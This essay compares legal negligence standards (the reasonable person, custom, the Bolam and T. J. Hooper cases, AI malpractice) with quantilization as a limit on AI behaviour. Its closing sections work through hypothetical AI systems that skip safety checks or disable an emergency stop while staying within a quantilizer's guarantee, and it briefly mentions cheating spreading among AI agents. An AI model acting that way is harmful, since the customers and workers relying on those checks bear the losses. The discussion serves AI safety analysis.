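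Openly weighing the cost of safety against the expected harm may even count against a defendant. Jaeger cites experiments by the economist W. Kip Viscusi in which mock jurors awarded punitive damages against companies because they had done this. Anyone who builds a machine that decides by such calculations and records them should expect jurors to dislike those records.

### Average, efficient, considerate or justifiable

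If most jurors aren't weighing costs and benefits, it is less clear what "reasonable" means to them, or what it ought to mean. Legal theorists have proposed several answers. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) divides them into statistical (descriptive) theories and prescriptive (normative) theories.

The main statistical theory is that the reasonable person is the average person. Menlove would be negligent if most farmers in the district would have taken the rick down. Under this theory, people can find out in advance what the law expects of them, and judges can't easily invent new duties. But it excuses any carelessness that is common enough. Taken literally, it also has odd results. US Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that the statistically average American was a married, working, 35-year-old white woman with a high school degree, and that no court should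 treat a seventeen-year-old suspect as if he were that woman.

British judges have long called the reasonable person "the man on the Clapham omnibus," after a bus to a London suburb. In 2014 Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court wrote that evidence from actual passengers about what they would have done would be irrelevant, because the passenger is only a way of describing a legal standard that the court applies.

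Under the most influential prescriptive theory, which comes from the Hand formula, the reasonable person makes the choice that is justified by its costs and benefits. Other theorists base the standard on the character of a prudent and benevolent person who cares about other people's safety for its own sake. Leslie Bender, a feminist legal scholar, argued that tort law should focus on safety and on help for the injured, rather than on reasonableness and economic efficiency. A considerate farmer would probably have spent £30 to take down the rick, whatever the formula allowed, because people were sleeping next door. But it is hard to say how much kindness the law can demand. Benjamin Zipursky, a scholar of tort law, observes that negligence law plainly doesn't require defendants to excel.

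Gregory Keating and Arthur Ripstein base reasonable care on fair terms between free and equal people. For Keating, reasonable care fairly reconciles the liberty of those who create risks with the liberty of those who may suffer from them. On this view, Menlove would need a rule he could defend to Ruscoe and Bickley. They could hardly object to haymaking, since the whole district depends on it and it always carries some risk of fire, but they could object to a rule that lets a farmer ignore five weeks of warnings to save himself some work. This account explains better than the formula why it matters who benefits and who is in danger. But it gives jurors less guidance in a close case, because sincere people disagree about which risks are fair.

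These theories often agree, which is partly why courts have never had to choose among them. Many law professors also accept more than one. Eric Martínez and Kevin Tobia surveyed more than 600 law professors, and Tobia and colleagues report the results. About 84% thought that judgments of reasonableness should consider what is ordinary or customary, and 70% thought they should consider what is good, such as what is just or fair, but only 40% thought they should consider what is efficient.

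### Between the average and the ideal

In *The Common Law*, Holmes described the law's measure as the "ideal average prudent man." Tobia argues that this phrase, though it sounds contradictory, is close to how people think. On his hybrid theory, people judge what is reasonable by combining a belief about what people usually do with a belief about what they should do.

Tobia tested this with questions about quantities. In the first experiment, 48 people recruited online gave the reasonable number or amount of 20 things, such as hours of television watched in a day or lies told in a week. Participants in an earlier study of what people consider normal had estimated the average and ideal amounts of the same things. The mean reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 questions, when chance would predict about a third of them. In a second experiment, 59 people answered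 as if they were jurors, and it did so for 18. If the reasonable amount were simply the average or simply the ideal, the answers should have scattered on both sides of it.

A third experiment, with 217 people, used 13 quantities closer to real legal disputes. Separate groups estimated the average, ideal, reasonable and "legally reasonable" amount of each. The reasonable and "legally reasonable" amounts each fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 quantities. The table gives some of the mean answers from the second and third experiments.

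| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Lies told in a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Amount cheated on taxes | $605 | $136 | $247 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 12.8% | 22.2% | 18.5% |
| Hours to think over a risky business offer | 17.8 | 32.3 | 33.3 |

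The legally reasonable amounts in the table are all closer to the ideal than to the average, and the last is slightly beyond the ideal. If the hybrid theory is right, the standard will loosen somewhat when people start to believe that others behave worse, but by less than their belief changes.

The evidence has some weaknesses. In the third experiment, once Tobia took the ideal into account, the judged average significantly improved predictions of the legally reasonable amounts but not of the plain "reasonable" ones. Group means can also mislead. If half of a group answers with the average and the other half with the ideal, the mean falls in between even though nobody combined the two. No court would accept $247 of tax evasion as reasonable, so participants were probably saying how much cheating they would tolerate or expect, not whether someone had broken a legal duty.

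Tobia and 16 colleagues repeated the study in ten countries, with 2,351 participants and 33 questions. This time they compared medians, which are less sensitive to a few extreme answers. In every country except India, the legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal, or equaled one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. The amounts varied widely between countries. Italians thought 20 loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighborhood were legally reasonable, and Americans thought 10 were, but each figure lay between the average and the ideal that other participants in the same country had given.

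The figure for India was only 30%, no better than chance. The Indian data had other oddities, such as an ideal share of bullied students that was higher than the average share, which suggests a problem with the translation or with participants' attention. The percentages also depended on counting ties in the theory's favor. When Tobia and colleagues counted only amounts strictly between the average and the ideal, the result fell to 48.5% in Lithuania and to zero in India, though it stayed above half everywhere else. The pattern seems real but less universal than the headline percentages suggest.

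Lucien Baumgartner and Markus Kneer trained a classifier to distinguish descriptive words from evaluative ones and applied it to uses of "reasonable" in Reddit comments. It classed only 17% of the uses as purely descriptive, 53% as evaluative, and the remaining 30% as similar to "rainy," which describes something but often suggests that it is bad. These results fit a hybrid theory only loosely and suggest that in everyday speech people mostly use the word to express approval. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) still concludes that the evidence as a whole favors an intermediate standard over either intuitive cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral test.

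Judgments of reasonableness also depend on how things turned out, though no theory recommends this. In a 1996 experiment, mock jurors read about a therapist who had to assess whether a patient was dangerous. 24% found the therapist negligent when told that the patient had later become violent, but only 6% did when told that there had been no violence, although the therapist had done the same thing. Courts nearly always judge reasonableness after an injury, so real jurors already know that the risk came true.

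Since 2025 researchers have tried to predict such judgments with language models. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published studies of human judgment, one of them on negligence, with models in place of people. Each of nearly 10,000 decisions came from a session with no memory of the others, so Arbel could randomly assign versions of a case, as in an ordinary experiment. Like Jaeger's participants, the models gave more weight to what others do than to costs and benefits. They were better at identifying which facts matter to people than at estimating how much those facts matter, overstating some effects and understating others.

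Arbel suggests that judges could consult a model much as they consult a dictionary, without treating its answer as final. In *Majoritarian Signals*, Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026) likewise propose using the majority views found in such models as evidence of what open-ended legal standards mean. From either approach, a court would at best learn what most people think is reasonable. Lord Reed's objection to calling the bus passengers as witnesses applies equally to simulating them.

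### Children, poor judgment and expertise

The judges refused to adjust the standard for Menlove, an adult with poor judgment, but American courts do adjust it for some people. Under the third Restatement, jurors compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and a child under five can't be negligent at all. This doesn't apply when a child does something dangerous that adults normally do, such as driving a car. A person with a physical disability has to be as careful as a reasonable person with the same disability, so a blind pedestrian isn't negligent for failing to see a hole. An adult's mental disability doesn't affect whether their conduct was negligent.

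Under Section 12 of the Restatement, jurors should take a person's exceptional skill or knowledge into account as one of the circumstances. Chief Justice Tindal's opinion in *Vaughan v. Menlove* contains a useful example, although he used it to make a different point. A chemist leaves two ingredients together that are harmless separately but can catch fire when combined. A lodger who did the same might have had no reason to worry. But the chemist knows the danger, so a reasonable person in the chemist's position would have kept the ingredients apart.

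Adults with poor judgment must still meet the ordinary standard, while adults with rare expertise may have to exceed it. The Hand formula helps explain this difference. The chemist can see the risk immediately and remove it in a few seconds, so the burden of the precaution is tiny, whereas the lodger would have had to study chemistry first. Lowering the standard for poor judgment, by contrast, would leave the neighbors in just as much danger and give every defendant a reason to claim it.

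Expertise is only one of the circumstances that negligence law considers, so a racing driver isn't negligent every time she drives below her best on an ordinary road. But if a child runs out and she could easily have steered around him, she can't defend herself by showing that most drivers would have hit him. This is the closest negligence law comes to a rule for an agent with superhuman abilities, however courts respond to proposals for a "reasonable AI" test.

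Jurors don't necessarily adjust the standard as the Restatement recommends. In the experiments reported in *How to make a reasonable person*, participants started from the defendant and kept the attributes that seemed normal. When they imagined how the harm might not have happened, they focused on actions that were both relevant and abnormal. This is a sensible way to find the mistake that led to an accident, but it depends heavily on each juror's idea of what is normal.

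### Whose reasonable man?

For most of its history the reasonable person was a reasonable man, imagined by men of a particular kind. Lord Reed traced the tradition to Roman jurists, who measured conduct against the good father of a family. In 1873 the journalist Walter Bagehot identified English public opinion with "the bald-headed man at the back of the omnibus," meaning the ordinary educated middle class. Jewel (2019), writing in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, describes the reasonable man as a male, a disciplinarian father and a judge, and argues that his supposed reason has historically served to justify inequality. The legal scholar Mayo Moran noticed that he often bears "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge."

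Some experimental evidence supports this suspicion. Arbel cites a 2020 study in which people judging someone else's harmful act relied more on what they would have done themselves than on the standard of a reasonably prudent person. If judges and jurors do the same, the standard is external to the defendant but depends on who is judging. A workplace might have seemed reasonably safe for generations because the men who assessed it were not in danger themselves. Martha Chamallas, who writes on gender and tort law, says that the view that reasonable care should make a workplace equally safe for women and men is only recent.

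One reply is that these were mistakes in applying the standard, and were wrong by the standard itself. The legal scholar Jody Armour wrote about "reasonable racism," the idea that a racist fear might excuse someone because many people share it. The excuse could succeed if "reasonable" means average, but it fails on any prescriptive theory, since a prejudice doesn't become justified by being widespread. This reply works well against prejudice that a court recognizes, but less well against prejudice that the judge and jurors share and regard as common sense.

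Some courts and scholars have instead changed the imaginary person, for example by asking how a reasonable woman would have seen the situation. This can bring in facts a male judge would have missed, such as why a remark was frightening. But every person differs from the average in many ways, and a court that adjusted for all of them would end up with the defendant's own point of view, the rule Menlove's lawyers asked for. Tobia calls this a difficult problem for every theory of reasonableness. The usual compromise is to adjust for what a person could perceive or physically do, but to require the same level of concern for others from everyone.

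Arbel's reply is to measure what ordinary people think. Judges have relied on intuition partly because they had nothing else, and once they have evidence of public opinion, they will have to explain any departure from it. This would help where a judge's views are out of touch. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), who study simulating jurors with language models, also see uses for such tools but warn of their risks. The majority can be prejudiced too, as it once was about women becoming lawyers, and a judge who wanted to reject its view would need a basis other than public opinion.

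## When does common practice count as careful enough?

Jaeger's mock jurors paid more attention to what other companies did than to whether a precaution was worth its cost. Defendants often argue that they only did what everyone in their trade does. Custom is the closest thing in negligence law to a descriptive baseline, and judges have been warier of it than jurors seem to be. If a trade had to meet only its own usual practice, its members could lower the standard by all being careless.

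### Two tugs without radios

The leading American case is *The T. J. Hooper*, in which Hand wrote the opinion 15 years before his formula. In March 1928, two tugs each towed three coal barges up the Atlantic coast toward New York (Hand, 1932). They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter, in fair weather around midnight on March 8. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak and later sank, but rescuers saved both crews.

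Radio forecasts could have warned the tugs in time to turn in at the breakwater, but neither tug had a working radio. The crews had brought their own sets, partly as toys, but these were broken. Hand wrote that only one line equipped its tugs with radios, in a passage Whitney reproduces for an economics course. The owner of the two tugs could therefore truthfully say that it had done what most of the business did.

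The tugs' owner lost anyway. Hand agreed that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but refused to make common prudence the test because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection to the barges. The owner paid only half of the damages for the lost barges because they were in poor condition, with pumps that failed.

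The decision is narrower than its best-known lines. Some tugs had radios, so there was no settled custom of going without them, and Hand acknowledged that this made the case easier. A court that sides with the more careful members of a trade doesn't have to invent a precaution.

A trade can be slow to adopt a worthwhile precaution even if nobody in it is foolish. Suppose a radio costs a tug owner $50 a year and prevents $500 a year in expected losses, but $460 of those losses would fall on the barges and their cargoes. The radio saves the tug owner only $40, so buying it leaves him $10 worse off. Other owners make the same calculation, and going without a radio becomes the custom.

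The barge owners could have offered to pay for the radios, or hired the one line that had them. Custom probably deserves more trust where customers understand a risk and can choose another supplier. It deserves much less where the people in danger were not party to the deal, like the tenants beside Menlove's hayrick.

### Evidence, but not the test

Section 13 of the third Restatement of Torts turns Hand's view into a general rule that following custom is evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it. Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is likewise evidence of negligence, but a jury may still find that the person took reasonable care. A later draft from the institute that writes the Restatements, quoted in Peters (2024), calls customary practices "probative but not determinative."

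Custom can show that a precaution was feasible. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (New York, 1982), a glass bathtub door shattered and badly cut a tenant. Many landlords had been replacing such doors with safety glass for years, so this landlord could hardly claim that the danger was unknown or the remedy impractical. The court treated the custom as powerful evidence, as Hurwitz and Lu (2026) note in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, but not as the definition of reasonable care.

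A custom may also reflect experience that no single witness could supply. Jurors see one accident, while people in the trade have seen thousands of jobs go well and a few go badly, and they may have settled on their practice for reasons that nobody wrote down. Jurors should also hesitate to rule against a common practice because the verdict condemns everyone else who follows it.

Another reason to respect custom is that people rely on it. Drivers expect others to keep to the usual side of the road, and a driver who alone adopts a better arrangement will cause a collision. In such cases, being careful mostly means following the custom, whatever anyone thinks of it.

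These reasons are stronger in some cases than in others. In 1928, radios were so new that the habit of sailing without them showed little about whether they were worth having. Hurwitz and Lu make the same point about AI, where customs are too recent to contain much accumulated learning.

### The exception for medicine

For most of the twentieth century, American doctors, unlike tug owners, were judged only by whether they had followed their profession's custom. Jurors couldn't consider whether the custom itself was any good. Peters quotes William Prosser, who wrote a leading treatise on torts, as saying that the medical profession could set its own legal standard simply by adopting its own practices.

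The English version takes its name from John Bolam, who received electroconvulsive therapy for depression in 1954. The hospital gave him no relaxant drug and used little physical restraint, and the convulsions fractured his pelvis. Doctors disagreed about both precautions because relaxants carried a small risk of death and some thought holding a patient down made fractures more likely. In *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent in following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

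The Bolam test is more permissive than a rule that requires doctors to follow the majority. If 80% of specialists use a relaxant and a respectable 20% don't, both groups are safe from liability. That makes sense when the evidence is unsettled, since a court that picked a side might well pick the wrong one. But it raises the question of who decides whether the 20% are respectable.

In *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a judge may reject professional opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, for instance because the experts never properly weighed the risks against the benefits. A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties had suffered brain damage after a hospital doctor failed to come when a nurse called. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come, but argued that she would not have inserted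 a breathing tube, the only thing that would have saved him. Expert witnesses disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have inserted one. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion only rarely, and they did not reject it here. Inserting a tube in a small child is risky, so the experts who would have waited had a defensible reason, and the boy's family lost.

The Supreme Court of Washington State went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had visited two eye specialists for years about irritation that they blamed on her contact lenses. When they finally tested her for glaucoma, she was 32 and had permanently lost much of her sight. The specialists showed that their profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 people of that age had the disease. The court still ruled that they were negligent, reasoning that the test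 was simple, cheap and harmless. It quoted Hand on lagging trades and Holmes on the difference between what people do and what they ought to do.

The decision shows what can go wrong when judges overrule a profession. The court considered the cost of testing one patient, but its rule would apply to all of them. If a test costs $5, finding one case among 25,000 patients costs $125,000. If the test also gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients, it frightens about 250 people for each case it finds. The expense might still be worthwhile to save someone's sight, and Helling's repeated complaints may have made her more likely to have the disease than the average young patient. But the specialists had a reason for their custom, and the court barely addressed it.

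Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute on the standard of care for doctors. An early version of the bill referred to the skill that other members of the profession *practiced*, but the final text referred to the skill they *possessed*, which can exceed what they usually practice. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the state's supreme court relied partly on that change to hold that the rule in *Helling* had survived.

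National guidance has since moved in a similar direction, though more cautiously. The American Law Institute's members approved a restatement of medical malpractice law in May 2024, according to the institute's *Torts* (2024). Section 5 of the approved draft, which the Healthcare Perspectives Blog reproduces, requires doctors to show the level of care, skill and knowledge that comparable providers would consider competent in similar circumstances. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that custom informs this standard but doesn't determine it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a 2025 article in *JAMA*, adds that juries can sometimes override customary practices that fall short of contemporary standards.

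Suppose nearly all surgeons believe a competent surgeon should use a safety checklist, but 70% of them skip it. A surgeon who skips it follows custom but probably falls below the standard in Section 5. The profession's opinion still matters a great deal, because the draft refers to what similar providers regard as competent, and a jury can't simply substitute its own idea of good surgery. State courts can also decline to follow the restatement, which isn't binding.

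### Should AI developers set their own standard?

*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) considers whether custom should protect AI developers as it can protect doctors. Courts created the exception for doctors when medicine had little prestige and doctors were fighting among themselves, so Choi rejects the idea that doctors earned it through degrees, licenses or public trust. In Choi's view, an occupation needs the exception when the science is uncertain enough that practitioners must rely on judgment, serious harm sometimes follows even from good work, and society needs the work despite that harm.

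Under those conditions, jurors are likely to blame practitioners for bad luck. The mock jurors made this kind of mistake when they judged a therapist more harshly after learning that a patient had become violent. If doctors expected to be blamed this way in every case, some would stop treating the sickest patients.

AI development meets the first condition only in part. Developers choose network designs and training settings largely by trial and error, without a good theory of why some choices work. But Choi argues that much of the rest is routine or follows established mathematics, and that developers can measure a model's errors more easily than errors in ordinary software. Experts might therefore come to agree on basic standards, and jurors could then apply the ordinary standard of reasonable care. The second condition clearly holds, since a model approximates the world and even a competent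 developer's model will sometimes make harmful errors.

Choi thought in 2024 that the third condition did not yet hold, because people could manage without AI services. He therefore recommended strict liability for now, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Early American aviation law also used strict liability. In 1938 the first Restatement of Torts classed flying as ultrahazardous, partly because aircraft were not yet a common or essential means of transport. Choi expected that as AI became essential, courts would switch to a standard of professional custom for work on which experts disagree and ordinary care for the rest.

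Rebecca Crootof, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2024, uses OpenAI to show how this choice could change the outcome of a lawsuit. In 2023, the company published a list of risks from its models and described its efforts to reduce them. Under ordinary reasonable care, a jury could find that those efforts were inadequate or that OpenAI should have released the technology less widely. Under a custom standard, OpenAI could plausibly win by arguing that it did more than most similar companies.

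Common practice is also a less reliable standard when the field is small. Hundreds of thousands of doctors contribute to medical custom, so no doctor can change it much alone. If only five companies build the most capable systems, each company's conduct is a fifth of the custom by which a court would judge it. A few of them could lower the standard without agreeing to, if commercial pressure led each to skip the same precaution.

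Crootof also points out that a judge, not a jury, chooses which standard applies, and that later courts may find the choice hard to undo. But courts can apply different standards to different things a developer does. They already apply the ordinary-care standard to a pharmacist who carelessly fills a prescription with the wrong drug, because reading a label takes no professional judgment. A developer might likewise deserve some deference for picking an unusual training method, but not for ignoring a clear warning of danger.

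### Written standards as evidence

Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American cases about technology and found that a written technical standard usually gives a company no firmer protection than unwritten custom. Compliance with a standard almost never settled a case, and noncompliance alone rarely did. Judges mostly treated standards as material for expert witnesses, who used them to explain what competent engineers do.

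In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla wanted to cite an engineering classification under which its driver-assistance system needed constant human supervision. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the classification as prejudicial, but the judge allowed it. In August 2025, the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. Tesla could use the classification to support its argument, but that did not settle whether the argument was right.

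Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat early AI standards the same way, as evidence rather than as safe harbors, which protect anyone who complies. Standards for railroads and cars followed years of accidents, whereas committees are writing AI standards before much experience exists. A standard may also address the wrong risk or the wrong party. A chatbot company could follow every step of a general risk-management framework and still have no plan for a teenager who talks about suicide. Legislatures can create safe harbors, and some American statutes already presume that a product is safe if it meets certain standards.

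This prediction seems sound for American negligence law, but it rests on fairly few reported cases, very few of them about AI. Early AI disputes may also set little precedent. In January 2026, the press reported that several suits against the chatbot company Character.AI had settled before higher courts could rule.

Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, warns that injured people may cite a company's internal policies and public commitments as the standard it failed to meet. That could reward companies for promising nothing. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts often want proof that somebody relied on a voluntary safety program, or that the program made matters worse, before they treat it as a legal duty, which reduces this risk.

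### Falling short by not using AI

Custom can also come to require a new technology. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, published a statement on how existing English law applies to harm from AI. It concluded that professionals could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent member of their profession would have used it. The statement does not bind courts, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes, but judges will probably pay attention to it.

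Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes the taskforce's three examples. A radiologist doesn't use an affordable AI system that is extremely good at finding tumors. An auditor doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could ever check. A solicitor doesn't tell a client that AI could help review a huge number of documents. The radiologist looks very much like the owner of the tugs, because both could have used a cheap and effective device.

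But an English radiologist would have a better defense than the tug owner. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) expects the Bolam test to remain central, so the radiologist could call respected colleagues who also read scans unaided. The patient would then have to show that the colleagues' position fails the logical analysis that *Bolitho* requires. If, in every 1,000 scans, the system finds three more cancers but sends 80 healthy people for biopsies, a sensible radiologist could decline to use it. If it sends only two, the colleagues will need a much better reason than habit for reading scans without it.

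Using the system carelessly can be negligent too. The taskforce expects professionals to investigate a tool before relying on it, understand it well enough and supervise its output. This is hard for radiologists if the system is usually more accurate than they are. They have to exercise their own judgment, but overruling the system may make the patient worse off, and courts have not yet said how often a careful professional should overrule it.

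A patient can also go uncompensated when everyone has acted reasonably. If a doctor sensibly relies on a good system and the system is wrong, a negligence claim against the doctor will probably fail. The patient could sue the developer instead, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that Britain's strict liability for defective products probably doesn't cover pure software. Developers of general-purpose models are also unlikely to be liable for uses they could not have foreseen.

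The taskforce's conclusion complicates Choi's case for strict liability. If competent radiologists have to use AI, it is hard to argue that society can easily do without it. Choi's framework would then favor more deference to developers' customs at the same time as doctors and auditors come to depend on what those developers build. I think this is a reason to doubt the third condition as a test for deference. A service that everyone needs may deserve protection from unfair verdicts, but its customers are also less able to leave if its customs are bad.

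### When a group writes its own limit

A group adapts its customs to the law, so they are not independent evidence of what the group thinks is wise. In the late 1890s, many doctors saw X-rays as an interesting toy. Hurwitz and Lu describe how courts nevertheless began to admit X-ray images as evidence in malpractice cases, and advisers soon told surgeons to take them in difficult cases, mainly to protect themselves. Medical custom changed partly because doctors wanted to be ready for court.

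The same incentive can keep a custom from improving. If following the majority were a complete defense, no tug line would have a legal reason to buy the first radio, and every line would have a reason to hope that radios didn't become common among its rivals. Under Hand's rule, courts can judge the other lines against a single careful one, so a minority's better practice is valuable evidence.

Deferring to a group's common practice is also safer when somebody else can discipline the group. A doctor who escapes a lawsuit may still have to answer to a licensing board, while most people who build AI systems are not licensed. Choi may be right that licensing doesn't explain how the medical exception began, but licensing still makes the exception's effects less worrying. But even licensed professionals may be reluctant to testify against one another, which critics of the medical exception have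 called a conspiracy of silence.

Judging an AI by its peers raises all of these problems, and more if those peers are other AI agents, among which cheating can spread. *Bolitho* offers a modest safeguard that doesn't require judges to run the profession themselves. Members of the group may defend their usual practice, but they have to explain why it makes sense, and an outsider decides whether the explanation is sound.

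## Where do the two kinds of limit agree and disagree?

Judges can reject a trade's reasons for its custom, but a quantilizer takes its base distribution as given. The two kinds of limit therefore disagree when a common practice is bad. They also disagree about good practices that nobody has tried yet.

### Reasonable conduct as a target

Rane's 2024 paper for a machine learning conference argues that AI researchers should make reasonable conduct an explicit goal. Many AI systems now do work that people used to do, so Rane asks how society governs the people who do that work. American law relies on reasonableness almost everywhere. Courts use it to decide what a contract meant, whether a driver was careful and whether a police officer used too much force. AI researchers mostly measure their models' intelligence, but Rane wants models to be reasonable as well as intelligent, because a person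 can be intelligent without being reasonable.

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Rane mentions a Manhattan judge who fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers would have known to check whether a junior colleague had missed or misread a relevant case, but they didn't expect their research assistant to invent cases.

Rane warns that the reasonable person is easily confused with the average person. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) describes the legal standard as that of a prudent person who "exercises average care and avoids negligence," but in a trade where the average worker is careless, nobody can exercise average care and also avoid negligence. The paper includes a prompt that tells a language model to label answers as reasonable, neutral or unreasonable. The prompt asks for "ordinary prudence," which is closer to the legal phrase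 but doesn't tell the model whether "ordinary" means "usual."

Rane offers no formula for reasonable conduct because Rane thinks it depends too much on circumstances for anyone to specify in advance. The standard resembles a ban on driving too fast in bad weather, which requires judgment, more than a speed limit of 25 miles per hour, which applies in all conditions. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a Nevada trial judge told jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt was about 7.5 on a scale of zero to ten. The state's supreme court reversed, holding that the concept is qualitative. Rane therefore recommends studying closely how models behave instead of relying on a few overall scores. Without a formula, reasonableness is harder to build into a system than quantilization, which needs only a base distribution, a proxy utility and a value of q.

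### A check that most people skip

Suppose a company has a record of 1,000 decisions in which maintenance workers chose whether to carry out a $500 check before returning a machine to a customer. Without the check, the machine has a 1% chance of failing and costing the customer $100,000. The workers skipped the check 950 times.

Under the Hand formula, skipping the check is negligent, because the check costs $500 and would have prevented an expected loss of $1,000. Over the whole record, the workers saved $475,000 and caused expected losses of $950,000. They can show that skipping is the custom, but a court can find that the custom itself falls short of reasonable care, as Hand did in *The T. J. Hooper*. The 50 decisions to check make that finding easier, because they show that the check is practical. Real jurors may be more forgiving if, like Jaeger's mock jurors, they care more about what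 others do than about costs.

Now suppose the company builds a 0.1-quantilizer from this record and scores each decision by speed. Skipping the check is faster, so the top tenth contains only skips, and the system never does the check. Its expected hidden cost is $1,000 per decision, compared with $950 for the workers. This is far below the guaranteed limit of $9,500, yet every one of the system's decisions would be negligent if a person made it.

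The bound is useless here because it is higher than the cost of the worst available action. Even a maximizer that skipped every check would have an expected cost of only $1,000. If people do something at least 10% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer can do it every time, so the bound restrains only what is uncommon among people. A larger q doesn't solve the problem, because a 0.96-quantilizer would still skip about 99% of the checks, and even imitation would skip 95%.

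Correcting the score only partly solves the problem. Suppose the designers notice the problem and score each decision by its full expected cost, so that checking ($500) ranks above skipping ($1,000). Checks make up only 5% of the record, so skips fill the other half of the top tenth, and the system checks only half the time. To make it check every time, the designers would have to lower q to 0.05 or less, which would at least double the limit on every harm they haven't noticed.

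The example violates the assumption in *When to use quantilization* that designers will remember to penalize their own frequent mistakes. A worker who makes 20 of these decisions a year and skips 19 checks will see a failure about once every five years, and the customer bears the loss. Because this common mistake rarely causes harm, people can repeat it for years without learning that it is a mistake.

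Negligence also depends on the price of the precaution. If the check cost $1,500, skipping it would be reasonable, but the quantilizer that scores speed would behave as before, with the same bound.

| | Quantilization | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| What does it judge? | A probability distribution over actions | Usually a single act |
| When does it apply? | Before the system acts | After someone suffers harm |
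| What counts as harm? | Any hidden cost, whether or not anyone notices it | Injury from a risk that a reasonable person would recognize |
| Does frequency excuse? | In effect, yes: what people often do, the system may always do | Generally no, though custom is evidence |
| Does it allow unprecedented acts? | No | Yes, if they are careful |

The two limits agree on most conduct. Both allow a careful, routine repair, and both discourage sabotage, which is rare and wrong. They disagree when a common practice is careless or when few people take the careful course.

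Neither limit requires anyone to know what an AI was thinking. A quantilizer's bound holds regardless of what leads to the harm, and courts often look at outward conduct instead of hidden intentions. Rane gives examples from contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a court enforced an offer that one side said was a joke, because the other side could reasonably have taken it seriously. A Canadian tribunal later held an airline liable for false information its chatbot had given customers, without having to work out whether the chatbot meant it.

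### Whole records and single acts

A quantilizer's guarantee concerns probabilities, so one bad decision doesn't violate it. By contrast, courts deciding negligence cases usually consider the moment that caused the accident, not the person's wider record, as Fennell explains in *Accidents and Aggregates* (2018). A lapse by a driver who almost never loses concentration counts the same as a lapse by one who does so every day.

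Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, uses airplane cargo doors to show how strict this is. Courts weigh costs and benefits to decide how well an airline must build a door and how often someone must inspect it. If one inspection before each takeoff is enough, the airline needn't pay for a second. But an inspector who forgets the required inspection is usually negligent, even though a reasonable person might forget once or twice in a lifetime. In the maintenance example, a worker who did 999 checks and forgot one would normally be negligent if the unchecked machine failed, even though this worker skips checks at 1/950 of the usual rate in the trade.

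Courts see very few of these lapses. Grady cites an estimate that drivers make an error every two miles but have a collision only once every 61,000 miles, or about 30,000 errors per collision. Of the 950 skipped checks, only nine or ten would likely lead to a loss that a customer could sue over. The threat of a lawsuit may make workers more careful but can't guarantee it, whereas a quantilizer limits the odds of a lapse before anyone is hurt.

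The contrast is less sharp when the defendant has relied on a machine. Fennell discusses a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient once in a million operations. Another look would have taken a moment, so the surgeon appears negligent. If a sponge-counting machine fails equally often, a court may instead ask whether a more reliable machine would have been worth the money, and could decide that it wouldn't. The legal scholars Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat worry that this difference will lead people to choose machines even where human care is better value. But there is a reason to treat the two differently, since a machine's failure rate can show that an error was rare, while jurors see one moment of the surgeon's career and can't tell whether it was typical.

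An AI that logs its decisions resembles the machine in this respect. A court could examine something like the distribution that quantilization limits, but it would ask whether improving that distribution was worth the cost. The maintenance system would fail this test too, since skipping 1,000 checks saves $500,000 but causes expected losses of $1 million. The defendants would also be people or companies. According to Lawfare, a negligence claim against the users of an AI system would fault them for using it carelessly. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) instead proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that allows for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions.

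### Disasters that people rarely cause

Suppose workers disable a machine's emergency stop to finish sooner once in 10,000 decisions, causing $10 million of harm each time. The expected cost is $1,000 per decision. If disabling the stop scores well on speed, a 0.1-quantilizer may do it once in 1,000 decisions, at an expected cost of $10,000 per decision. Over a million decisions, workers would disable the stop about 100 times, and the system could do so up to 1,000 times without violating its guarantee.

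A court would find negligence in every instance brought before it. A company couldn't defend one of these disasters by pointing to the 999,000 decisions that caused no such disaster, or by proving that workers sometimes do the same thing. Rane holds that a record of erratic behavior doesn't excuse an AI or the people responsible for it, just as it wouldn't excuse a person. If anything, a developer who knows that a model sometimes behaves this way has more reason to prevent it.

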